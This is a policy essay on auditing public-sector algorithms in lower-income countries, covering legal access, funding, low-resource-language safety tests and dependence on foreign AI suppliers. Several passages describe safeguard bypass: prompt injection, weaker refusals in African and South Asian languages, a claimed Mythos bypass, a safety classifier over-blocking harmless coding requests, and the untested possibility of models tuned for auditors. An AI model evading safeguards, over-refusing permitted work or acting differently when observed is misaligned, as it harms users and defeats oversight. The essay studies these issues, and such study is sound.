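After splitting 2,874 records by sex and age, the auditors probably had few deaths among young women to analyze, so the percentages for that group may be imprecise. Records from the system's other hospitals would have helped make them more precise, but a faster computer would not.

GIZ, the German development agency, supported thirteen lighter assessments in Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific between 2022 and 2026. They included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a tool in Ghana that recognises cashew disease from photographs, and a language-model service that advises farmers in Kenya and India. The developers shared code, training data and documentation voluntarily, and Eticas reports finding problems worth fixing in every system. The farming service's team, for example, had checked its answers against curated questions but had no structured defence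 against prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into a model's input to hijack it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not call these assessments audits, because Eticas adapted its method to GIZ's needs and left out much of its full protocol. Their main complaint is that developers had no obligation to act on the findings and no reward for doing so. A team that carried out every recommendation gained no certificate, no advantage in public tenders and no recognition from a regulator.

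### A refusal in Telangana and a court order in Buenos Aires

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to link government records on its residents and decide who qualifies for welfare. In an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, Al Jazeera reported that one family lost access to subsidised grain because the system wrongly listed them as owning a car. A senior state official replied that earlier in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that the new system was transparent and accountable.

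The software performs entity resolution, which means deciding whether records with different spellings or addresses belong to the same person. It scores how similar two records are and treats any score above a threshold as a match. If the state lowers the threshold, the software catches more duplicate claims but also wrongly matches more people, some of whom lose benefits as a result. An auditor would want to know where the state has set the threshold and whom the errors affect.

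Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit Samagra Vedika, a system used by an Indian state. Public agencies had refused requests for the code and data, citing the rights of the vendor, Posidex. Indian law allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs such rights, but the agencies did not consider whether it did. Amnesty International therefore planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the commercial product on which Samagra Vedika is based, and send it invented records to see which ones it merged. The price was too high, and the audit ended. Buying access would have only partly solved the problem, because the state's version differs from the commercial product.

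Computing power might have mattered for entity resolution. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing every possible pair would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. Entity resolution software avoids most of these by first sorting the records into groups. But a test with 10,000 invented records involves at most 50 million pairs, and the vendor's own machines would have processed them. Free time on a shared computing cluster would not have provided the software licence or access to the state's files.

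Even a legal right to information may not be enough. A journalist who investigated Indian welfare algorithms writes for the Pulitzer Center that an appeals authority ordered an official to hand over files, but that the files never came.

In Buenos Aires, a judge with the power to demand records got much further. From 2019 the city ran a system that compared faces from street cameras with a national list of wanted people. By law, it could search only for people on that list or named in a court order. ODIA, an Argentine digital rights group, challenged the system in court in 2020, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. According to CELS's own account (2023), the judge, Andrés Gallardo, ordered an inspection of the monitoring centre, obtained the list, and then asked the national registry whose biometric data it had passed to the city. The police had made almost 10 million queries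 about 7.5 million people. According to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), the list never held more than about 40,000 people. A technical examination found that the city had loaded 15,459 people who were not on the list into the system.

A spreadsheet can compare two lists of this size. The examination depended on a court's power to enter the building and demand the records, and that power proved fragile. After the expert report arrived in July 2022, the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case. Another judge declared the system unconstitutional that September, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in April 2023.

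Nobody has yet established whether Buenos Aires's facial recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. The appeals court required the city to investigate this before restarting the system. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that one side proposed testing only the software's outputs, which civil society groups said was too shallow for a critical system used by the state. It also reports that a court told the two sides to agree on an institutional framework, a budget and a method. Costa's legal commentary on the case, *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, points to another obstacle, the vendor's claim to professional secrecy over its intellectual property. The system was still out of use when Amnesty International reported on it in 2026.

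The table compares what the auditors had in each case. The entries for computing power are judgements based on the data and methods described above.

| Case | Computing power | Data or system access | Legal power to compel access | Money | Staff | Findings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare model | Enough | Broad | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot Laura | Enough | One hospital | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
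| Thirteen light assessments | Enough for their scope | Broad, voluntary | None | Limited | Yes | Method and examples |
| Samagra Vedika | Enough | Refused | Weak | Too little for the licence | Yes | Method only |
| Buenos Aires, police records | Enough | By court order | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buenos Aires, software | Not in dispute | In dispute | Strong | Not agreed | No agreed auditor | No audit yet |

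### Is money the real limit?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the lack of audits is fundamentally a funding problem, because "capacity follows funded demand". They argue that neither technical difficulty nor expense can explain why there are so few, since small teams with modest budgets and public methods did all of Eticas's work in these regions. A development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for each engagement, and no law or funding rule required any of them. Where nobody has to commission audits, auditors have no work and few people train for the job. Funders could create demand by requiring audits of the systems they finance, much as American securities law created the modern financial audit industry in the 1930s.

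They support this with spending figures. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than half of one percent, or at most $21 million, for oversight and governance. About a dozen institutions provide most of the estimated $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development, and the authors know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They also don't expect the new government AI safety institutes to fill the gap, since these concentrate on frontier models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. Many governments have barely started on AI policy. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports the United Nations Panel's finding that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

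Most of the audits that a laptop could handle have not happened. Latin American governments run hundreds of algorithms, many of them presumably no harder to examine than the child-welfare model, and a shortage of chips cannot explain why almost nobody has examined them. This argument from cost is the strongest one, and it addresses a gap in the list of past audits. That list will tend to understate the importance of computing power, because an audit that a regulator never starts for lack of accelerators leaves no record.

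It is unclear whether funding audits builds local capacity to do them. In Eticas's cases, the funders paid for an outside specialist with years of experience, so these cases don't show whether continued funding would produce local auditors. Some local capacity already exists. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system for predicting teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta. It reconstructed the system from its published method and found that the test data was contaminated with training data. In Chile, the university group GobLab has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models. The survey describes no similar group auditing public systems in Sub-Saharan Africa, where funders might have to pay for years of training before local auditors could do the work.

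Later in their paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint", which fits poorly with their main claim. They mainly mean that a landslide warning is useless if no one can carry it to the village. The same is true of an audit report sent to a ministry where nobody has the authority or training to act on it. They also mention New York City's law on hiring software, under which fewer than 5% of covered employers published an audit. The legal duty created little demand for audits there, even though the city has far more lawyers and auditors than most developing countries have.

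The authors also have an interest in the conclusion. Eticas sells audits, Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, and a rule requiring an independent evaluation of every funded system would bring work to firms like theirs. Much of the evidence comes from Eticas's own files, including two reports that outsiders cannot read. But Eticas took no part in the Telangana and Buenos Aires cases, and computing power was not the obstacle there either. Those two cases suggest that legal power needs fixing before funding does. A larger budget might have bought Amnesty International a licence for EntityMatch, but only the state could have given it access to the system in use.

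### Chatbots in languages with little data

Most of these cases concern fairly small models that predict one outcome from a table of records. A ministry that offers citizens a chatbot built on a foreign general-purpose model faces a different auditing problem, and hardly any such audits are on record in lower-income countries. The closest example is the farming service in Kenya and India, which was assessed only lightly. With so little evidence, it remains possible that a lack of computing power will limit audits of this kind.

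Language is a good reason to want audits in lower-income countries. Developers do most of their safety training in English, and it carries over badly to low-resource languages, which have little digital text for models to learn from. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested models with harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using both literal translations and versions adapted to local culture. It measured the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. For most combinations of language and model, less than 10% of the English refusal signal remained. The models represented the literal and adapted requests as nearly identical in meaning, which the researchers think suggests that the models grasp the content of a request without connecting it to their safety training. However, a weak refusal signal does not always lead to a harmful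 answer, and a separate filter in a finished product might still block the request.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers. Safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models refused harmless requests in the less common scripts, and others gave unsafe answers. The 12.8% figure may sound worse than it is. If it counts only prompts judged the same in all 12 languages, and each language departs from the usual judgement independently, a departure rate of about 16% per language would produce it. A 16% error rate would still be serious in a public health chatbot, and an auditor who tested only in English would miss it.

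The study of African languages required access to the models' internals, so a regulator repeating it would need open weights and at least one suitable machine. The computing power needed is small at this scale. Suppose an auditor wants 1,000 test prompts in each of four languages, and native speakers spend ten minutes writing and checking each one. That takes about 670 hours of skilled work, while running the prompts once takes about four accelerator-hours at the speeds assumed earlier for a rented server. Grants currently pay for at least some of the human work. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), for instance, had support from a grant involving the Masakhane Research Foundation, which works on African-language technology.

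A November 2026 brief from the United Nations Panel examines how countries build AI capacity. According to a summary on the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* page, users can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages. The summary recommends developing test sets with native speakers. It also says that computing power, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story", because countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the Panel's view that countries can adapt modest language models using open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data. The Panel says that data and its governance have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment.

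This supports the view that hardware is not the scarcest input, though the brief is mainly about benefiting from AI and relates to audits only indirectly. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that the UN has long treated AI adoption as a condition of development, which may be why oversight gets less attention. The Panel also lists shared computing among its examples of how countries are building capacity, so it does not dismiss pooling.

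The Panel and Eticas differ more over what should come first. The Panel treats expertise and institutions as things a country can build alongside its computing, while Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect them to develop once somebody has to commission and pay for audits. Test sets in local languages would be useful either way, since a university can build them before any regulator has a mandate and auditors can reuse them on the next model. However, they would not have given auditors access to Samagra Vedika.

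## Dependence on foreign cloud, chip and model suppliers

A regulator with test sets, staff and a legal mandate still needs computers to run its tests. According to premise 2, renting them from foreign firms leaves the state exposed to those firms. The exposure is slight if the regulator can move an open-weight model to another provider. But when it has a duty to audit a closed chatbot, it cannot switch to another maker.

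### Location, ownership and chips

Governments often describe their goal as "compute sovereignty", a phrase with no settled meaning. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty", 2025), break it into three questions: how much AI compute is located in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the accelerators. A state that hosts an American company's data centre full of Nvidia chips has compute sovereignty only in the first sense.

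ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the results of a census of the public cloud, the part of the market that rents computing to any customer. The census covers nine providers with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. It counts cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. The nine providers had 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had accelerators. Of these countries, 24 had hardware suitable for training models and nine had hardware suitable only for inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions with accelerators, China 22 and the European Union 27, which leaves 57 for the rest of the world. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

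An audit consists mostly of inference, so having only inference hardware hardly limits a country's ability to carry one out. But most lower-income countries are not among the 33 countries, so a regulator there that rents from one of these providers will be using machines in another country. That country's laws might matter to an auditor, though the network delay would not.

In the census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have domestically owned data centres on their territory. This partly reflects the method, because all nine providers come from those places and no other country could have qualified. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningfully to a country's capacity. The census also counts a region with a hundred accelerators the same as one with a hundred thousand. It is therefore good evidence of where customers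 can rent computing power from a large firm, but much weaker evidence of how much a country has.

Almost every country depends on foreign chips, and most of the accelerators in the census are Nvidia's. A halt in sales would affect audits gradually, because it would prevent new purchases and make repairs harder but would not stop audits from running on chips already installed.

### Who runs the machines, and whose law reaches them

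It matters at least as much to an auditor which company operates the machines and which governments can give that company orders. Most large cloud companies operate the machines they own, but ownership and operation can be separated. For example, Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, and only staff who live in the EU operate it.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a government can claim legal authority over a data centre because it is on that government's territory or because the company that runs it is one of that government's nationals. The paper calls the operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook". The country whose residents' data the machines hold can also make a claim. If a Kenyan regulator rented accelerators in South Africa from an American provider to test a medical chatbot on Kenyan patients'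 records, South Africa, the United States and Kenya could all claim some authority over the work.

US authorities can obtain data held in South Africa by an American cloud provider without help from anyone in the country. A US court or agency can serve an order on the provider's headquarters, where the company has assets it could lose by refusing. Engineers there, or at a subsidiary that headquarters controls, can then copy files or close an account over the network. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American providers must hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, wherever they store it. China also has laws that compel its companies to give the government data held abroad. Governments can also use sanctions and export controls to order a company to stop serving particular customers.

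A legal claim does not by itself give a state control. If South African law forbade the disclosure, the provider would have to break one country's law or the other's. Richardson and colleagues say that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreement between the governments. A small state is likely to have less enforcement power than the United States.

To estimate how common this exposure is, the researchers searched for public information on data centres in 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the value, because they ran the biggest ones. Chinese companies operated 5% of the value, and companies from the host country at least 11%. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36%. They combined the 48% with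 an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and concluded that the US government might have legal authority over about 76% of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

That calculation treats every unidentified operator as non-American. If the unidentified operators had the same nationalities as the known ones, the figure would be about 89%. But poor public data on Chinese projects pushes the estimate up. The data also stops in late 2024 and uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, so the 76% is best read as "most".

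By value, American companies were the only identified data centre operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. The Chinese projects were concentrated in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both American and Chinese operators, so few governments can use the data centres on their own soil to play the two countries' suppliers off against each other.

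### What a supplier can do to an audit

A supplier can harm an audit in six ways, and which of them apply depends on how the auditor runs the model. The table entries follow from the technical arrangements described earlier.

| Harm | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model on a rented machine | Open-weight model on the state's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the service | Stops the audit | Interrupts it until the auditor moves | Affects repairs and new purchases |
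| Higher price | Auditor must pay or stop | Auditor can move | Affects new purchases |
| Unannounced change to the model | Possible | No | No |
| Contract terms against testing | Possible | Possible | Only in the model's licence |
| Observation of the audit | Built in | Possible | Only if a supplier keeps administrator access |
| Supplier hosts the audit of its own product | Usual | If the provider also made the model | No |

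For most audits, price is the least serious risk of relying on a supplier. Question-and-answer tests usually cost so little that even doubling the price would seldom stop them. But price did stop Amnesty International's audit in Telangana, because only one company sold EntityMatch.

Changes to a model make two audits hard to compare. If harmful answers fall from 10% in March to 6% in September, the company may have improved the model, or it may have added a filter that catches the kind of question the auditor asks. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it added a new safety classifier to its Fable 5 model in June 2026. The classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests. If it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. An auditor's results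 from early June would therefore not describe the product on sale in July. Anthropic announced the change and tells users when it blocks a request. If a company did not disclose such a change, the auditor would have to infer it from repeated tests.

Contract terms can rule out the most informative tests. A ban on trying to get round a model's safeguards is reasonable protection against criminals, but it also forbids an auditor from testing how easily a teenager could do so. An auditor who runs the test anyway loses access if the company's monitoring software closes the account. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Stanford HAI, notes that even the packages OpenAI offers to governments do not let them inspect or modify the underlying systems.

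A company that offers a model through an API can see an auditor's questions, and some companies also store them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. This is not evidence that Anthropic or anyone else prepares its models for particular auditors, but an auditor cannot independently rule it out.

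A supplier may also host the audit of its own product. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out accelerators and sell access to AI models, so a regulator could easily end up renting computing power from the company it is examining. The data centres that OpenAI is helping to finance abroad may be an extreme case, since Meinhardt and colleagues expect them to serve only OpenAI's own models. A government can make good use of donated computing power, but such gifts can create a similar conflict because the company decides how much to give. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

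### Suppliers that have cut customers off

Withdrawal is the harm that governments discuss most, and the only one of the six with several public cases. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara on 18 July. *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025), an agency report published by ThePrint, dates the suspension to Monday, 28 July. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, complaining that it could not reach its own data despite having fully paid for its licences, and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored all services on Wednesday, 30 July, shortly before the hearing.

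Nayara Energy and Microsoft both confirm that Microsoft restored Nayara's services, but nobody has established whether the suspension was lawful. Thyagarajan (2025), in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that the judge only allowed Nayara to withdraw its petition and to come back if the problem recurred, though Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favour. Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about continuing the service.

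The pressure in this case came from the EU, although neither Nayara nor Microsoft is based there. A supplier has to consider the law of every large market where it does business, so more governments can affect a customer's service than the supplier's nationality suggests. The speed of the remedy is hard to generalise from, because India is an enormous market with a court that acted within days, and Nayara has about 8% of the country's refining capacity. A data protection office in a country of five million people might wait longer.

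The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. President Trump sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in an executive order of 6 February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to JusticeInfo. Microsoft does not deny that the account was disconnected, but its president, Brad Smith, told journalists that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that the company says it stayed in contact with the court while the account was being disconnected.

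The dispute is about who made the decision. Microsoft later asked the UK Parliament to correct evidence it had given on the matter, and maintains that the court decided which users had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. If that is right, the case is weak evidence that a cloud company will cut off an institution. It would still show that a foreign government's sanctions can lead to one official losing an account while the official's employer remains a customer. A regulator whose head came under sanctions could also have to choose whether to remove that person's access.

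Suppliers also withdraw services without a government order. In a September 2025 message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry while reviewing allegations in *The Guardian* about an Israeli military unit. Smith added that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Even a defence ministry can therefore lose a service because its supplier disapproves of how the ministry uses it.

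The clearest example of this dependence for AI auditors came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, it received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreign governments and companies, and required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer.

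The two sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether the order was necessary. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own security. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

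American organisations regained access first. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a group of them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Defensive security research is close to what an auditor does, and Cyber Security News (2026) reports that over 100 security researchers had publicly objected to the ban because it hampered legitimate research of this kind.

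The US order that interrupted access to Fable 5 for 19 days would have forced any foreign regulator testing the model to stop. Good relations with Washington would not have helped, since the order treated allies and rivals alike. Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the episode increased Europe's appetite for AI of its own. A second cloud contract would not have restored access, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell the model, lost it at the same time. A regional GPU pool could not have run the model, because Anthropic keeps the weights. However, a 19-day gap in auditing a ministry chatbot that ran on Fable 5 would have been tolerable, because the chatbot would also have been down and the public would not have been using it.

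These cases show that suppliers can withdraw services within hours, usually at a government's prompting. None involved a supplier punishing an auditor for its work, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would risk its reputation to obstruct a small country's regulator. A company that wanted to do so would have subtler means than closing the regulator's account.

### "Sovereign" products from the same suppliers

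Companies have responded to these fears by selling products they call sovereign. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They found 25 countries, including Ecuador and Vietnam, where Nvidia had led or supported the construction of "AI factories", ready-made data centres often owned by the national telephone company. They also found 18 OpenAI for Countries partnerships, six of which deal only with education. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

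Cloud services can be divided into three tiers by who runs the machines. In the most common arrangement, an American provider keeps running them and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their stored files. This protects an auditor's archive better than a test in progress, because a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Special hardware can shield the data during processing, but it makes the system more complex.

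Such controls do not stop a supplier from withdrawing its services. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that the legal exposure remains. The promise applies only to Europe, so it does not protect an African regulator.

In the middle tier, a local company runs the cloud using the American firm's technology. S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of two other French companies, uses Microsoft's. US authorities then have no American operator to order to hand over data, although the local company still needs the supplier's updates. In the strictest tier, security-cleared local staff run the system on site, with no connection to the supplier's network and sometimes none to the internet. The supplier cannot switch it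 off remotely by ordinary means, though Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are. The main customers are defence and intelligence agencies.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the products often change the form of dependence instead of removing it. A country that builds on Nvidia's chips and software would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to a rival such as AMD. A partner can also withdraw, as OpenAI did when it chose to shelve its British data centre project, even though Britain is a rich ally. The survey's criticism is somewhat more credible because it goes against the interests of Stanford HAI's donors, who include Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These ties are also a reason to be cautious about its advice to accept some dependence on American firms. One author also consults for Google.

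What the companies sell also differs from what an auditor needs. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) borrows the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between a state's control over what crosses its borders and its ability to exercise authority effectively at home. Keeping data in the country helps a state control what crosses its borders. But a regulator trying to establish whether a chatbot misleads patients needs effective authority at home, and moving the server into the country does not make the chatbot easier to inspect.

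Yew and colleagues worry that companies will define sovereignty on their own terms. They compare the companies' products with the oil concessions of the 20th-century Middle East, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land in countries that remained formally sovereign. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came to buy a resource, whereas the AI companies come to sell one. It still shows how a state can own a facility that someone else controls.

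### Open-weight models

Nobody can revoke a model that an auditor has already downloaded. Its maker may go bankrupt, fall under sanctions or change the licence for the next version, but the copy will still give the same answers to the same questions. Even a model with 70 billion weights fits on an inexpensive portable disk. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the June order might have blocked new downloads, but auditors abroad who already had a copy could have kept using it.

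An open-weight model still needs hardware and someone to keep it running, and the very largest models need more than a single typical server. Shared computing complements open weights because a pool gives a poor country somewhere to run a model that no foreign company can take back. Renting computing power would also work, as long as the auditor could switch to another provider.

Open models also trail the best closed ones by some months. This gap matters less to auditors, who have to examine whichever model a public service uses, than to the official who buys the service's chatbot. That official may have to accept worse answers in Hausa, for example, to get a system that the state can inspect. The official's choice does more to determine the auditor's independence than anything the auditor can do later.

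Auditors can use open models as tools. A regulator that relies on a closed model to grade 200,000 answers can lose access to it overnight, or find the next year that it grades more strictly. Storing a copy of an open model avoids both problems, if the model is good enough in the relevant languages.

The supply of new open models is not guaranteed. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, most attempts to build models for particular languages and countries still adapt American open-weight models. Companies can stop publishing weights whenever they like, and governments could try to stop them from publishing. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models would be workable and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Existing copies would remain after a ban, but they would become outdated.

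### The argument that dependence is normal

One view treats dependence on foreign computing as an ordinary trade relationship. Most countries import their vaccines, aircraft and fuel, and few people think this prevents them from regulating those goods. An aviation authority can ground a foreign-built aircraft even if its own country makes none. On this view, a state should manage its dependence on foreign computing with good contracts and several suppliers instead of spending scarce money on machines. Brookings (2026) calls this approach "managed interdependence". It recommends that countries map their dependencies at each layer, from minerals to applications, tackle those they can realistically change, diversify their suppliers, and use technical standards and procurement rules to make switching easier.

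The cases support this argument up to a point. Suppliers want to look reliable, and both Microsoft and Anthropic worked to restore service quickly. Nayara's contract gave it grounds to go to court. CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* also judges full independence economically and technologically infeasible for most nations, but it warns that countries that depend on foreign companies can have their access restricted or revoked when geopolitics shifts.

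A contract can protect a customer against the supplier's own choices, for example by requiring notice before a price rise or a change of model and by guaranteeing the return of data. It offers little protection against the supplier's government, as Anthropic's customers learned in one evening when the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advises companies that such government controls may apply to requests sent through an API, including those from tools and agents built on the model. A ministry could therefore lose a chatbot bought from a local firm with no obvious American connection.

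Using several suppliers protects a customer only if they are unlikely to fail together. Within two weeks of the order to Anthropic, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 because US officials had asked it to stagger the launch, according to the newsletter *The Access List* (okhodjaev, 2026). A customer with contracts at both companies would still have been exposed to US government decisions through each of them. Choosing suppliers from different countries reduces this risk, but the customer then has to learn two systems and may displease two governments.

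The argument from trade is largely right about the computing itself. An auditor who works with an open-weight model can keep the weights, test questions and past results on a disk in the office, and rehearse once a year how to start again with a provider from another country. This would cost little and would protect against most of what a cloud company could do by closing an account. Backups solve the problem Nayara complained of, which was that it could not reach its own data. Some audits also need less protection than others. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of European ownership and location requirements, depending on how sensitive the work is, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. A regulator could likewise rent machines for routine language tests and keep patients' records, or tests that a provider must not see, on its own machine.

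The argument fails for closed models because diversification requires a substitute. When Fable 5 became unavailable, ordinary users could switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, but an auditor assigned to examine Fable 5 had no substitute. Aviation is different because an inspector can examine the aircraft in person, and its manufacturer cannot alter it from abroad during the inspection.

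Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* takes a position between self-sufficiency and ordinary trade. It proposes that countries pool a deliberately small amount of computing, enough to make their dependence reversible and their rules credible. It argues that a supplier can ignore a state's rules when the state has no fallback. One server would be enough for a regulator's own question-and-answer tests. A fallback for public services would have to answer citizens around the clock in every ministry that relied on a foreign model, and in most countries that would take more than a minimal amount of computing.

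## Whether holding computing power lets a state govern AI

The Portulans Institute claims that a small reserve of computing power makes a state's rules credible. This is one version of a broader idea, that governments can use compute as leverage over the companies that need it. Premise 3, that holding compute helps a state govern AI, depends largely on this broader idea. However, the best-known examples of such leverage come from large states, and a regulator with 200 accelerators does not simply have a small share of the power that the United States gets from its export controls.

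### Why compute looks like a useful point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things an AI developer needs. Once a data set or an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and no government can reliably take it back. Chips are physical objects, and a chip running one user's job cannot run another's at the same time.

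"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" identifies four properties that make computing power easier to govern. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and calculate how much work they can do. Its supply is concentrated, so a government with authority over a few firms can influence who gets advanced chips anywhere.

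Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties can give governments three abilities. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using powerful AI. A government could improve it by making cloud companies report very large computing jobs, which they already meter for billing. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what, for example by giving university researchers time on a state supercomputer. Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule, by withholding chips or, more speculatively, by requiring chips that a regulator can switch off remotely.

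Control over computing power is most useful for governing the training of very large models. Running a single copy of a finished model takes so little compute that Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find out which computers are doing so, and they recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone. Regulators in lower-income countries mostly have to deal with finished models in use, such as a ministry's chatbot or a hospital's triage tool, and compute gives them the least control over these.

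Control over computing power is becoming a weaker way to govern even the training of AI models. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training" and points out that models can now gain ability by using more compute while they answer. A developer could therefore stay below a legal limit on training compute and still offer a very capable system. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of this reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

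That range matters for laws with fixed computing thresholds, such as California's SB 53, which treats a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). After three years of 3-fold annual improvement, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.6 million accelerator-hours at the training speed assumed earlier. After three years of 60-fold annual improvement, one accelerator could do it in two weeks. The higher rate may well not last, but regulators still cannot rely on a fixed threshold.

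### Owning a cluster, hosting one, or neither

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, attributes this kind of power to states with jurisdiction over the central nodes of economic networks. These states can deny others access to the nodes and gather information from what passes through them. The United States can do both because Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American. Buying 200 accelerators makes a state a customer but doesn't give it such jurisdiction. The table shows what a small state could plausibly gain from each position.

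| Position | Visibility | Allocation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a modest cluster | Only of its own users | Full, on its own machines | Can expel its own users, and may have a fallback |
| Hosts a foreign company's data centre | Whatever its law makes the operator report | None, unless it negotiates a share | Inspections, fines and closure, though customers can go elsewhere |
| Neither | Records it can demand from local organisations that use AI | Can pay for rented time | Procurement, fines and courts |

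A state that owns a modest computing cluster mainly gains the power to decide who uses it. It can reserve time, without asking a company's permission, for a university that wants to audit a welfare system. But it gains almost no leverage over a company with a million accelerators of its own, because that company doesn't want to use the cluster and would lose nothing by being excluded.

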